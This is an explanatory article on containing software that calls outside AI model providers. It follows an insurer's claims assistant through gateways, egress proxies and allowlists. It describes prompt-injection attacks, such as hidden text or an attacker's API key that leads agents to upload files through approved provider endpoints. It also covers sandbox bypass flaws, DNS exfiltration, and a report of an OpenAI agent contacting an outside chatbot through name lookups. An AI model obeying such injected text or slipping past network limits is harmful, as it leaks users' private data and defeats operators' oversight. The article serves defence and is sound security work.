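# Sandboxing calls to outside AI model providers: what containment can and cannot achieve

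## What happens when a program calls an outside model, and what would it mean to contain the call?

Many organisations build software on AI models that they neither own nor host. A hospital or an insurer, for example, writes a program that sends text over the internet to a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which runs the model on its own machines and sends back an answer. The company that hosts the model is the provider, and the organisation whose program calls it is the operator. Operators often run such programs in a sandbox, an environment that limits which files, programs and network addresses the software inside can reach. People have long used sandboxes to contain software they don't fully trust, but a call to an outside model is harder to contain this way because the model runs on the provider's computers and the program must send data there to work.

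An insurer might, for example, build an assistant for its claims desk. After an accident, claimants upload photographs, repair estimates and doctors' letters. The assistant reads them, compares them with the policy and drafts a payment, which a claims handler then releases. The model belongs to an outside provider. The assistant reaches it through a gateway, a server that forwards model requests to one or more providers. A separate company runs the gateway. The assistant also has a connector, a link that lets it read from or act on another service. This connector links to an outside document-search company that indexes the insurer's old claims. Four organisations therefore handle each claim, and the insurer can sandbox only its own machines.

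### The request on its way out

When a handler opens a claim, the program assembles a request. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the contents for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and a claims assistant needs much the same: instructions, a list of the tools the program offers, and the conversation so far. The request goes out with an authorisation header, which usually carries an API key. This is a long secret string that identifies the customer's account, and anyone who obtains it can run up usage in the customer's name. Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, report that a single leaked OpenAI key led to 100 million tokens of use on the model GPT-5.4. (Tokens are the small pieces of text that models process and providers bill for.)

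Most programmers use a software development kit (SDK) instead of writing these requests by hand. The SDK is a client library that packs the request, attaches the key and unpacks the answer. It runs inside the insurer's program with the program's permissions, and handles the doctor's letter before the letter is encrypted.

The connection then uses TLS, the encryption that also protects ordinary web browsing. TLS covers one connection between two machines, and the receiving machine decrypts the data. If a message travels over several connections in a row, every machine between two connections can therefore read it.

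Before leaving the insurer's network, the request reaches an egress proxy, which checks the destination of all outgoing traffic against a list of permitted destinations, called the allowlist. The proxy often passes TLS traffic through without decrypting it. Anthropic documents that the built-in proxy in the sandbox of Claude Code, its coding agent, decides by the requested hostname and does not inspect the encrypted contents, and Docker describes the same limit in its own sandboxes. Such a proxy can confirm that a request is addressed to the gateway, but not whose medical history it contains. To see the contents, an operator can install a proxy that decrypts the traffic, inspects it and encrypts it again. CISA's *NSA Releases Cyber Advisory* (2019) calls this practice TLS inspection and treats it as a source of risk in its own right. It would let the insurer see what leaves its network, but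 would also add another machine that holds letters and keys in readable form.

At the gateway, TLS normally ends. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, set out the sequence for what they call an LLM API router:

1. The gateway checks a key that it issued to the caller.
2. It picks a provider account from a pool.
3. It attaches that account's own key and forwards the request over a new connection.
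4. It relays the answer and records the tokens.

The insurer's program never needs the provider's key, which is part of the gateway's appeal. By design, however, prompts, documents, tool results and answers all exist as plain text inside the gateway while it works. One popular open-source template for building such gateways has 25,400 stars from users and 1.25 million downloads, according to *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026).

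TLS ends again at the provider's front end, the server that receives requests for the model. Bolin explains that OpenAI's server builds the prompt from the pieces in the request. The server sets the order of the first items and supplies the content of a system message, the part of the prompt with the highest priority, while the customer's program determines the tool list and the instructions. The operator therefore knows what it sent but cannot check the finished prompt. The model then processes the prompt's tokens, and the answer starts back along the same route.

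### The answer, and the loop it sets off

Some answers are plain text for the handler. Others are tool calls, structured requests for the program to perform an action. "The model never runs anything on its own," Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains: the model produces the name of a tool and a set of arguments, and the operator's code decides what to do with them. (The exception is hosted tools such as web search, which the provider runs on its own machines.)

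A program that keeps calling a model in this way is an agent, and its cycle is the agent loop. The handler asks whether a repair claim is payable. The model returns a tool call for the repair estimate. The program fetches the estimate, adds it to the conversation and sends the whole conversation again. The model then returns a tool call to search for similar old claims, so the program queries the search company, adds the results and sends everything a third time. The model might then return a draft payment of €2,300. The loop stops when the model returns an answer with no tool call.

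Codex resends the whole history with each request because it keeps nothing on the provider's side between requests. OpenAI's interface also lets a request refer back to an earlier answer, but then the provider has to store the conversation. Either way, whatever a tool returns on the insurer's side goes out with the next request, so permission to read a file on the insurer's disk is also permission to send what was read to the gateway and the provider.

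Many sandboxes also cover only part of the loop. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox applies only to the tool that runs shell commands, and that tools from connectors must enforce their own limits. Claude Code's sandbox likewise covers shell commands and the programs they start. If an insurer turns on the sandbox in an off-the-shelf agent, that does not by itself contain the connection to its search company.

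The gateway also sees the model's answer in plain text and can change it. An altered sentence misleads a handler, who may notice the change, but the program runs an altered tool call with all the authority the insurer gave it. Xie and colleagues point out that an agent cannot tell from outside whether a response is exactly what the provider sent, and Liu and colleagues found no provider that enforces a cryptographic check between the customer's program and the model.

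Liu and colleagues tested 428 gateways and caught nine injecting malicious code, but they drew their sample from online marketplaces and free public lists, the cheap end of the market. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, tested 20 services and confirmed no injection in 3,332 responses, though four services returned tool calls when the request had switched tools off. Their requests were harmless and stand-alone, so they might not have set off an attack aimed at a working agent. An insurer with a reputable gateway probably faces a lower rate than nine in 428, but it would still be relying on the gateway company's conduct, since nothing in the connection prevents the gateway from altering responses.

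### Instructions hidden in documents

The danger can come from the claimant as well as from machines along the route. In prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that a model reads, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides text in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview. A claimant could do the same in a repair estimate, and the draft payment would be wrong even with secure connections, a trustworthy gateway and a competent provider.

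According to David C, the weakness arises because a language model makes no inherent distinction between data and instructions. Programmers fixed an older attack, SQL injection, by marking user input so that the database never treats it as a command. But a model receives the insurer's instructions and the claimant's estimate as one run of tokens and predicts what comes next. He doubts that anyone will fully fix the weakness, and advises developers to limit what a model can do when it treats data as instructions.

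Developers have made the attack much harder since he wrote that in December 2025. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that attackers failed in all 129 browser scenarios when Anthropic tested its Claude Opus 5 model. On a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, their success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, compared with 5.5% for the previous model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model to date on an external benchmark for injection through documents and other outside material. Willison (2026), the software developer who named prompt injection, agrees that the training is working. Even after a trial in which some 6,000 attempts failed, he still advises against deployment where a successful attack could do irreversible damage. His caution suits a claims desk, because anyone can file a claim, a fraudster can file several,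 and one success may pay for all the failures.

Training against injection also depends on distinguishing the user's words from everyone else's. In February 2026, as part of an internal exercise, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into pasting a malicious prompt into Claude Code. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that the agent sent secret credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 runs. The instruction came from the legitimate user, so the model's defences had nothing unusual to detect. A claims handler who pastes in a paragraph from a claimant's email puts the assistant in a similar position.

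### Four things to protect

Anthropic uses "containment" to mean enforcing boundaries on what an agent can do, as opposed to supervising what it does. For a call to an outside model provider, the term covers four aims.

Secrecy of the data means that only the parties the insurer has chosen can read the doctor's letter. Integrity of the answer means that the insurer receives exactly what the requested model produced in response to the insurer's unaltered request. Continued service means that answers keep arriving on busy days. Limiting the actions that follow means that the program does only what the insurer allows, whatever the answer contains.

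A control can achieve one of these and do nothing for another. Xie and colleagues built a gateway that handles plain text only inside a protected area of the processor. It gives the customer a hardware-signed statement, called an attestation, that proves which code runs there. This protects secrecy and integrity, because the gateway's owner cannot read or alter requests and answers. But the owner can still make a request fail, and if the model produces a harmful tool call, for instance because of a doctored repair estimate, the gateway delivers it unchanged.

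Limiting an assistant's actions takes more than a list of forbidden steps. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, observes that harm can arise from a combination of authorised actions, none of them harmful alone. For example, the assistant may be allowed to read a doctor's letter and to query the search company. If it puts the diagnosis into the query, it discloses medical information through two permitted steps.

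| Hop | Who controls it | What is readable there | What is at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims program | Insurer | Everything | Secrecy (what goes into the request); actions (the place to refuse a tool call) |
| SDK | Its publisher writes it; the insurer installs and runs it | Everything, including the key | Secrecy, integrity, service |
| Egress proxy | Insurer | The destination; the contents too if the proxy decrypts | Secrecy, service |
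| Gateway | Gateway company, or the insurer if it runs its own | Everything | All four |
| Provider's front end | Provider | Everything | Secrecy, integrity, service |
| Model | Provider | The finished prompt | Integrity; actions (injected text can become a tool call) |
| Document search, through the connector | Search company | Queries and the indexed claims | Secrecy, service; actions (results can carry injected text) |
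| Payments system | Insurer | The draft payment | Actions |

The insurer controls the first and last rows of the table but little in between. A sandbox can enforce rules only on machines its owner controls, but the call is useful only if data leaves those machines. Keys can avoid this problem because, as Anthropic reasons, credentials that never enter a sandbox cannot leak from it, whatever goes wrong inside. The doctor's letter can't be withheld in the same way, because the model needs it to assess the injury. The insurer can remove the claimant's name and policy number, but at some point further cuts make the answer worse, and whatever remains has to be sent to the provider.

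The insurer also cannot assume that the provider will enforce the insurer's rules. Anthropic found that its own servers could not distinguish requests sent from inside the sandbox of Claude Cowork, its desktop agent, from any other customer's requests.

The difficulty affects the four aims unequally. Except with hosted tools, a tool call has to come back to the insurer before anything happens, so ordinary code can refuse a payment above a set amount or to an unfamiliar account, whether the cause was a fraudulent claimant or a dishonest gateway. David C recommends safeguards of this kind, outside the model, and suggests as a rule of thumb that a model processing a party's material should have no more privileges than that party. No check on the insurer's side can restore the secrecy of a letter that the gateway has already decrypted. Doubtful answers and outages have partial remedies, such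 as redoing the arithmetic in the insurer's own code or having a handler work the claim by hand.

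## What can an organisation enforce on its own side of the connection?

The insurer's program sends data from a machine the insurer controls, so the insurer can restrict where data goes, which program sends it, what it contains and how much leaves. It could instead leave those decisions to the model's training or to a person who approves each step, and agent developers tried both before turning to fixed boundaries.

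### Why training and approval leave a gap

Claude Code originally asked its user for permission before it wrote a file, ran a command or used the network. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of these prompts and paid less attention to each one as the number grew. Many of the requests may have been harmless, so the approval rate alone isn't proof of carelessness, but a user who has approved many prompts in a row is less likely to notice a harmful one.

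Anthropic then added a sandbox in which shell commands can run without a prompt as long as they stay within set limits. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that permission prompts fell by 84% in the company's internal usage. This figure doesn't measure how many attacks the sandbox stopped, but a user who once faced 100 prompts would now face 16, few enough to read with some care.

A second model can also approve or block the agent's commands, as in Claude Code's auto mode. That reviewer wrongly blocks only about 0.4% of harmless commands, but it lets through about 17% of the actions in which the agent oversteps its task. Training the main model to resist prompt injection also fails to stop some attacks, especially when the attacker is persistent. In one test, attackers succeeded against the older Claude Opus 4.7 in about 0.1% of single attempts, but in 5–6% of cases when they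 could adapt over 100 attempts.

Neither kind of supervision helped in Anthropic's phishing exercise, where Claude Code sent out credentials in 24 of 25 runs and the person who might have objected was the one who had started the task. All the runs used the same prompt, so the figure is not a general success rate for phishing. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the environment would have prevented the leak, either a network rule that blocks the upload or a file rule that blocks access to the credentials. Such rules work the same way whether the harmful action results from a fraudster's instruction, a colleague's instruction or the model's own mistake.

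### Closing the network by default

Under default-deny networking, no traffic leaves the sandbox unless a rule allows it. Engineers often start by setting variables that tell programs to send their traffic through a proxy. In *How to force AI agents to use an egress proxy* (2026), the engineer simedw explains that this enforces nothing, because any program can ignore the setting and open its own connection, even though most software, including the OpenAI and Anthropic SDKs, follows it. The block therefore has to be enforced in the network, below every program inside the sandbox.

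In simedw's production system, each agent run gets its own virtual network, with a firewall that the agent cannot change. The firewall accepts traffic only to the proxy's address and port and drops everything else. A separate rule blocks the agent from other services on the machine that hosts it. *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* (Tuttle, 2026) describes a different design at the cloud company Vercel, where the firewall runs outside the virtual machine and redirects the machine's traffic without any cooperation from the programs inside.

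If the insurer sets this up correctly, a hijacked claims program cannot contact a fraudster's server directly, but some legitimate software also stops working. In Claude Code's sandbox, most database drivers can't connect even to a permitted host, because they ignore the proxy settings and have no other route to the network. Anthropic's documentation offers the workaround of running such a program outside the sandbox, where it has the user's full access.

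An operator also has to check what happens when the sandbox can't run or blocks something. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. If it is turned on but a required component is missing, the agent by default runs commands without it. When the sandbox blocks a command, the agent may ask to retry it outside the sandbox. Administrators can disable both fallbacks. New network destinations also trigger an approval prompt by default, which again leaves the decision to a tired reviewer. A strict setting, available since version 2.1.219, refuses unlisted destinations without asking. That suits a claims desk better, since a claims handler has no good way to judge an unfamiliar network address.

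### What an allowlist decides

Once the firewall blocks every other route, all outbound traffic has to go through the egress proxy. The insurer's allowlist might contain just two outside names, the gateway and the document-search company. The proxy would then block every other destination, including the servers of whoever wrote a malicious repair estimate.

The proxy should look up the numerical address behind each name itself, because a permitted name can point to an address inside the insurer's own network, either by mistake or because an attacker has changed the name's record. On some cloud machines, programs can get temporary credentials from one such address. The proxy in simedw's system rejects private and internal addresses, then connects only to the address it has checked. Claude Code added a narrower check in version 2.1.284. Earlier versions connected to whatever address an allowed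 name pointed to.

An allowlist controls where a program can connect, but not what it does there. As simedw points out, a firewall rule that permits Anthropic's address permits every model, every operation and every customer's key at that address, so data can leave through an approved provider. Broad entries make this worse, and Anthropic warns that allowing a large site such as GitHub can open a path for stolen data. Anthropic's built-in proxy relies on the hostname the program supplies, so code inside the sandbox may be able to reach a host that is not on the list.

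An organisation can also reduce a sandbox's access over time. Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) describes a sandbox that downloads its software packages first, then loses network access before the agent starts work. The insurer could install the assistant's libraries this way and remove the package sites from the list before the first claim arrives. An emergency exception tends to widen access. In OpenShell, a sandbox system from the chip company NVIDIA, an address that an operator approves during a run stays permitted until someone destroys the sandbox, according to NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance*.

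### Which program, and which request

A plain allowlist gives every program in the sandbox the same access. The claims assistant might use a small utility to turn PDF files into text, which doesn't need to contact the gateway. OpenShell can restrict access by program. NVIDIA's *Customize Sandbox Policies* explains that each rule pairs a destination with a list of programs, and the proxy allows a connection only when both match. If a malformed estimate compromises the PDF utility, it still can't send anything to the gateway.

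A program's filename is easy to fake, so OpenShell computes a cryptographic fingerprint of the file the first time it runs. If someone later replaces the file, the fingerprint changes and the proxy refuses the connection. This works only if the first version was sound. The fingerprint also identifies the program as a whole, so a compromised client library running inside the claims program has the same permission as the program itself. If a rule names a general-purpose interpreter such as Python, every script the interpreter runs can qualify.

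To control individual requests, the proxy has to decrypt them using its own certificates, which the sandbox accepts as genuine. The insurer could then allow searches of old claims, block requests to delete them, and limit the assistant to a particular model. Such rules work well when the address or type of request reveals its purpose, but less well on free text, because a diagnosis in a search query looks much like any other search term. Simple pattern matching can also miss secrets that have been encoded. In Anthropic's phishing exercise, the prompt included an instruction to encode the credentials before sending them.

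When OpenShell inspects traffic, its default mode records forbidden requests but still forwards them, so that operators can test their rules against real traffic. NVIDIA advises operators to switch to enforcement once the rules are right. If an insurer forgets to switch, OpenShell will keep logging violations without blocking them.

Decryption also causes practical problems. Programming languages keep their lists of trusted certificates in different places, and if an operator misses one, some program reports an error. The quick fix is to turn off certificate checking, and simedw warns that agents are "very good at finding tempting fixes". Some programs accept only one particular certificate and will reject the proxy's regardless of settings. A proxy can also interrupt service. simedw found that the Anthropic SDK kept waiting when a provider's connection died halfway through an answer. By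 default, Linux takes about two hours to detect a connection that has failed silently, so simedw shortened the wait to seconds.

Vercel decrypts traffic only for destinations where a rule requires it, which limits the number of readable requests. Both Vercel and Cloudflare create a separate certificate authority for each sandbox, so compromising one does not expose the traffic of the others. The insurer still has to guard a decrypting proxy as carefully as it guards the claims program.

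### Keys that the agent never holds

A proxy that can rewrite requests can also keep API keys out of the sandbox. Docker's *Credentials* describes how Docker's sandboxes do this. The agent holds a meaningless placeholder. When it sends a request to the model provider, a proxy on the host machine puts the real key in the authorisation header and forwards the request. If a malicious instruction makes the agent reveal everything it holds, the attacker gets the placeholder instead of the key.

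Which hosts receive the key matters as much as the substitution itself. Vercel's firewall adds a key only to requests for the service the operator names, and the operator can restrict it further to one operation. Claude Code has a similar feature, but if the operator names no hosts for a key, the proxy supplies it to every host on the allowlist. The insurer's allowlist includes two outside companies, so the search company could then receive the gateway key. Claude Code's feature also requires the proxy to decrypt traffic. Without decryption, the placeholder goes out unchanged and the server rejects it, so the real key is not exposed.

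Operators have to find all their keys before they can protect them. By default, commands in Claude Code's sandbox can read nearly the whole computer, including files that hold credentials, and Anthropic supplies no built-in list of which files to protect. An operator can use a search pattern to hide only part of a file, but if the pattern matches nothing, the real file stays readable by default. When a program doesn't need the file, blocking it completely is safer.

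These measures prevent anyone from copying the key and using it later from another machine, but they don't stop the agent from misusing the key while it is running. If the key can release payments, a hijacked agent can ask the proxy to release one, and the proxy will attach the key as usual. To limit this misuse, the insurer has to give the key few powers, such as permission to draft a payment but not to release it.

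### Removing personal data before sending

Tuttle suggests that an operator's own proxy could redact sensitive fields before a request leaves. This is simple for the labelled fields in an insurance claim, where ordinary code can delete the policy number or replace the claimant's name with "Claimant A". The insurer can keep the real name in a table on its own machines and put it back into the draft letter.

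A doctor's letter has few labels. The patient's name may appear in a sentence about her brother, and a photograph may show a number plate. Redaction software has to predict which words and images identify someone, so it will miss some. Even if it removes every person's name, a rare injury and the name of a small town may together identify the claimant.

Redaction can also remove information needed for the assessment. If the software deletes all dates from the letter, the letter no longer shows the model whether treatment began before the accident, which the insurer needs to know. Replacing the dates with intervals, such as "three days after the accident", keeps the order of events and hides the actual dates. Age presents a similar choice because it helps to identify a person but also affects how long an injury takes to heal. The insurer should therefore test whether redacted claims get different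 assessments from complete ones.

Different recipients need different amounts of detail. The model may need the diagnosis to assess an injury, while the search company needs only the type of damage to find similar repair claims. If the organisation applied a single redaction rule to all outgoing traffic, it would send either too much to the search company or too little to the model.

### Caps on volume and spending

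The insurer can also limit how much data the assistant sends. Suppose each task may send at most 50 KB. A 2 KB file of secret keys would fit into one task, but a 5 GB customer database would need 100,000 tasks. At 400 claims a day, an attacker who used the full allowance of every task would need 250 days to send the database, long enough for someone to notice.

The cap therefore helps against bulk theft but does almost nothing to protect small secrets. A typed doctor's letter is only a few kilobytes, so the cap doesn't protect any individual patient.

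The 50 KB cap is also hard to maintain with real claims. An agent that resends the whole conversation with each request uses up its allowance quickly. If the first request is 10 KB and each of the next four is 10 KB longer than the one before, the five together come to 150 KB. Photographs are larger still, and if the insurer raises the cap to 5 MB to make room for them, the same database could leave in only 1,000 tasks, or two and a half days of claims. It helps to set separate caps, so that the insurer can allow large uploads to the gateway, where the photographs have to go, and keep queries to the search company very short.

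In simedw's system, each sandbox has a maximum bandwidth and a maximum number of connections, which stops one runaway agent from taking over the shared line. These limits don't cap the total amount of data sent, so a slow transfer can still move a large file given enough time.

The same proxy tracks spending by reading the token counts in the provider's answers and charging them to the right customer. An operator can use these counts to cut off an agent stuck in a loop. The final count is available only when an answer arrives, so requests already under way can push the bill past the limit. The proxy counts only the traffic that passes through it, so to guard against a thief using a stolen key from another machine, the insurer needs a spending limit at the provider or a key that never enters the sandbox.

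### Logs, and the activity that isolation hides

Since all traffic passes through one proxy, the proxy can log it. In OpenShell, the log entry for a refused connection lists the destination, the port, the program and the reason. The insurer can use these entries to correct its rules or to spot a PDF utility that suddenly tries to reach the internet. The proxy should write its log outside the sandbox, so that a hijacked agent can't edit it.

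A log is least useful for actions that the rules permit. Anthropic observes that if a document containing malicious instructions causes the agent to send data through an approved service, the log shows only a successful, authorised request. Anthropic therefore prefers to inspect the results of tool calls before they reach the model, although this adds delay and catches only some attacks. The insurer could instead log the full contents of requests, but it would then have to protect the medical letters copied into the log.

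Strong isolation can also hide an agent's activity from a company's existing security software. Many companies run endpoint detection software, which watches the programs on staff computers for signs of an attack. Anthropic's Claude Cowork runs code in a virtual machine, and corporate security teams evaluating it asked why their software could not monitor what happened inside it. The isolation that contained the agent also blocked the monitoring software, which could identify the virtual machine only as a single process. Anthropic now lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this does not replace live monitoring. A company that must monitor every endpoint has to resolve this gap before it deploys such an agent.

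### How these boundaries have failed

According to the documentation for sandbox-runtime, the Anthropic library on which Claude Code's sandbox is built, an allowlist with no entries would block all network access. But the software restricted the network only if the list had entries, so an empty list left it unrestricted. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw as low severity, at 1.8 out of 10. In *allowedDomains* (2025), the security researcher Aonan Guan objects that this score underestimates the danger. He has a point, because the flaw affected the users who had asked for complete isolation.

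A GitHub user reported the problem on 18 November 2025, and Guan reported it independently three days later. Anthropic fixed the library in version 0.0.16 on 24 November, and Claude Code in version 2.0.55 on 26 November. The public warning covered only the library. In Claude Code's release notes, Anthropic listed a fix to name lookups but did not call it a security fix, so many users had no reason to check whether their data had been exposed.

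In a second flaw, two parts of the system read the same hostname differently. The proxy approved the connection because the name ended in a permitted domain, but the operating system stopped reading earlier and connected to a different host. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* reports Guan's finding that the flaw had been present since the sandbox became generally available on 20 October 2025. Anthropic says it committed the fix on 27 March 2026 and shipped it in version 2.1.88 on 31 March, three days before Guan reported the problem. Guan dates the fix to version 2.1.90. By either account, even a carefully written allowlist could be bypassed for more than five months. Guan complained that Anthropic issued neither a CVE identifier nor a release note about the flaw.

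Other failures come from paths that nobody thought to close. To find a server, a computer normally sends the server's name to a lookup service, and a program can hide data in the names it sends. A Docker network with no route to the internet still provides a lookup service by default, so simedw blocks lookups inside the sandbox and leaves them to the proxy. CircleID's *OpenAI Agent Bypasses Internet Restrictions Through DNS* reports that an OpenAI research agent used name lookups to communicate with an outside chatbot during training. IPv6, the newer internet addressing system, is also easy to overlook, because firewall rules written for the older IPv4 system don't apply to it. The simedw sandbox has IPv6 turned off.

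Even a supplier that knows sandboxes can have overlooked exits can miss one. In August 2026, Tuttle listed lookup services and misread hostnames among the known causes of sandbox bypasses. Two months later, Smalley (2026), in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, reported that the security company AIR had found a new bypass in Vercel's own sandbox, where an agent could use certificate checks to send data outside the approved network.

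Settings that come with a document or project can weaken the boundary meant to contain it. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws in which Claude Code ran code before its user had agreed to anything. In the clearest case, the code came from a project folder that the user had not yet chosen to trust. Until version 2.1.285, a project's settings could also re-enable retries outside the sandbox after the user had forbidden them. The general remedy is to take security rules only from the operator and ignore any that come with a document or project.

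Based on its own incidents, Anthropic advises using standard isolation tools rather than custom ones. The standard tools in its products held, including the software that separates virtual machines and the filters that limit the requests programs can make to the operating system, but the allowlist proxy Anthropic had written itself failed. Attackers and researchers have tested the standard tools for years, whereas a new proxy has had little testing. An insurer can follow this advice for the isolation itself, but will usually still have to write its own rules about claims, keys and recipients.

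An organisation can at least test the sandbox's restrictions from inside after each update, by trying to reach a forbidden address and read a protected file. A test with an empty allowlist would have exposed the first Claude Code flaw within seconds. Such tests would probably have missed the hostname flaw, because the proxy did refuse ordinary forbidden names.

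## How can data leave through the provider's own approved address?

A fraudster could become a customer of either company on the insurer's allowlist, the gateway or the document-search company. Suppose he opens an account with the search company, gets an API key and hides it in a repair estimate, with an instruction to upload the insurer's old claims using that key. If the assistant follows the instruction, the egress proxy lets the request through because the destination is on the allowlist. The claims arrive in the fraudster's account, where he can download them.

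Allowing a model provider's address creates the same opening because, as simedw warned, the rule also allows requests made with any customer's key and every operation available at that address. Besides answering prompts, OpenAI's API, for example, stores files, runs batches of requests and keeps searchable collections of documents.

### How files left through Anthropic's own API

In October 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger examined a new feature of Claude's code interpreter, where Anthropic's chat service runs code. The feature gave the interpreter network access, limited by default to a short list of sites that supply software packages. Rehberger noticed that the first entry on the list was Anthropic's own API.

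The Embrace The Red blog post *Claude Pirate* describes an attack built on this. A user asks Claude to summarise a document that contains hidden instructions. Claude follows them, gathers private data and uploads it to Anthropic's file storage through the Files API, using the attacker's key. In the demonstration, the data was the user's most recent chat, which Claude could look up through a new memory feature. Each upload could hold up to 30 MB, and an attacker could send several.

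Rehberger's attack worked on the first attempt, but Claude's training then made it refuse repeatedly, partly because a readable API key inside a document looked suspicious. He eventually made the instructions look harmless.

Rehberger reported the problem to Anthropic on 25 October. An hour later Anthropic closed the report as out of scope, classing it as a model safety issue rather than a security vulnerability. He disagreed: "Safety protects you from accidents. Security protects you from adversaries." His argument is persuasive here because the default network setting gave a deceived model somewhere to send the data. On 30 October Anthropic confirmed that such reports were in scope and blamed a process error for the closure.

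Anthropic's documentation had already warned of this kind of leak, and advised users to watch Claude and stop it if it used data unexpectedly. Organisations can also turn off the interpreter's network access, and Anthropic's *Create and edit files with Claude* recommends that cautious ones start with it off. Access is on by default for individual plans and off for new Enterprise customers. The page gives two conflicting defaults for Team plans, so the owner of a Team account should check the setting. Turning off network access doesn't stop connectors from communicating. An insurer whose own program calls the API can't use this remedy, because the program needs to reach the provider's address to work.

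The same route was still open in January 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Cowork. Two days later, *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, by the security firm PromptArmor, demonstrated the attack on Cowork. A user connects a folder of confidential property documents, then uploads a Word file found online. The file appears to contain helpful instructions for the agent, but it also holds text too small and pale to see. Cowork follows the hidden text and uploads a loan estimate, including parts of social security numbers, to the attacker's Anthropic account, without anyone having to approve any step. The attacker can then ask Claude questions about the estimate.

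PromptArmor ran this demonstration on Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. In a separate test, the larger Opus 4.5, which resists injection better, also leaked customer records. Neither Rehberger nor PromptArmor measured how often the attack succeeds, and newer models would probably refuse more often. But when a model did follow the injected instructions, the network controls did not stop the data from leaving. Willison (2026) points out in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* that Cowork restricted outgoing traffic to a list of domains partly to prevent this kind of theft.

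Anthropic had told Cowork's users to watch for suspicious actions. PromptArmor agreed with Willison that this was unfair to non-programmers. Apostol (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* that Anthropic first stressed the user's responsibility, then confirmed that it planned to update Cowork's virtual machine and change how it interacted with the API.

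### An allowlist entry as a grant of capability

In Anthropic's later account of the Cowork case, the egress proxy worked as designed. It passed the request because the destination was Anthropic's API, but allowing that API also allowed uploads to any Anthropic account, so the files still reached an attacker. Anthropic had thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations. It now recommends treating each entry as a "capability grant", because every function that a program can reach through an allowed domain is open to attack.

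Before adding an entry, an operator should therefore ask what a stranger with an account at the provider could receive, which is more useful than asking whether the provider can be trusted. Even if the search company deserves the insurer's complete trust, a stranger can receive the insurer's files through its service if customers are able to upload documents. He may receive very little if customers can only run searches.

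Anthropic fixed this by adding another proxy inside Cowork's virtual machine. The proxy decrypts requests to Anthropic's API and passes only those that carry the token issued to that session. It rejects requests that carry an attacker's key, even if the key is valid. It also blocks headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch material from elsewhere. In October, Rehberger had similarly suggested that the sandbox should let Claude communicate only with the logged-in user's account.

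The check has to run on the client's side because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from any other customer's. An upload with the attacker's key is theft only because it started inside someone else's virtual machine, and the request contains no record of where it started.

If the proxy runs inside the virtual machine, a program that takes full control of the machine might be able to interfere with the proxy. An operator that builds its own proxy can run the check outside the sandbox, where the agent can't change it.

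### Malware that uses a provider as a mailbox

Attackers can also use a trusted provider to communicate with malware already inside a network. Malware often needs to receive commands and return results, and a connection to an unfamiliar server may expose it. Microsoft's *SesameOp* (2025) describes attackers who avoided such a connection by communicating through OpenAI.

Microsoft's incident responders discovered the malware in July 2025, in a network where the intruders had been for several months. The purpose appeared to be espionage. The malware used OpenAI's Assistants API, a feature for building custom agents, to collect encrypted commands from an OpenAI account. It ran them on the infected computer and posted the encrypted results back to the account.

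The malware used OpenAI only to store and pass on messages, without running a model. Microsoft says the attackers exploited no vulnerability or misconfiguration. OpenAI disabled the key and account it believed the attackers had used. The Assistants API was due to close in August 2026, but any service that lets a customer store text and read it back could be used the same way.

Reading the traffic would have helped little, because the attackers encrypted the commands and results before sending them. Knowing which programs contact the provider is more useful. Microsoft published a search that lists them by name, with the number of devices and days involved. At the insurer, that list should include the claims program but not the payments server.

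Per-program rules like OpenShell's don't stop code that runs inside a permitted program, and the SesameOp attackers loaded their code into legitimate Microsoft developer tools. Checking which account each request used would probably still have stopped them, because the malware carried its own key. But that check has to cover the whole company network, because this kind of malware may infect an ordinary office computer that was never in a sandbox.

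### Tying traffic to the operator's account

An operator can copy Anthropic's fix without the provider's help. The operator's egress proxy decrypts each request to the provider and either refuses any key but the operator's own or replaces whatever key it finds with that one. A proxy that keeps keys out of the sandbox already does part of this, but if it only replaces its placeholder with the real key, it may forward an attacker's key unchanged. The proxy also has to handle every type of credential the provider accepts. Anthropic, for example, accepts both API keys and OAuth tokens, which are temporary credentials issued after a login.

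Some providers help enforce account restrictions through a tenant-restriction header. The operator's proxy adds this header to each request to list the accounts the company permits, and the provider refuses requests from any other account. This avoids the difficulty in the Cowork case because the header marks the request as coming from the operator's network.

Anthropic's *Enforce network-level access control with Tenant Restrictions* describes a header that limits access to organisations the network operator lists. It is available to customers on Enterprise plans and to organisations that use the API through Anthropic's developer console. The header covers API keys as well as the chat service and desktop app, so it would block an upload made with a fraudster's key from a network that applies it. The operator can list up to 500 organisations, but each one added is another account that could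 receive the operator's data.

Google Cloud has a similar header, which covers Vertex AI, its service for calling models. Google Cloud's *Supported services* does not list the separate address of the Gemini API for developers. Under Google's setup instructions, the proxy adds the header to requests to all addresses ending in googleapis.com, including those of both services. An operator that also uses this broad pattern for its allowlist opens the Gemini address, where the restriction may not apply. The operator should allow only the exact address it needs.

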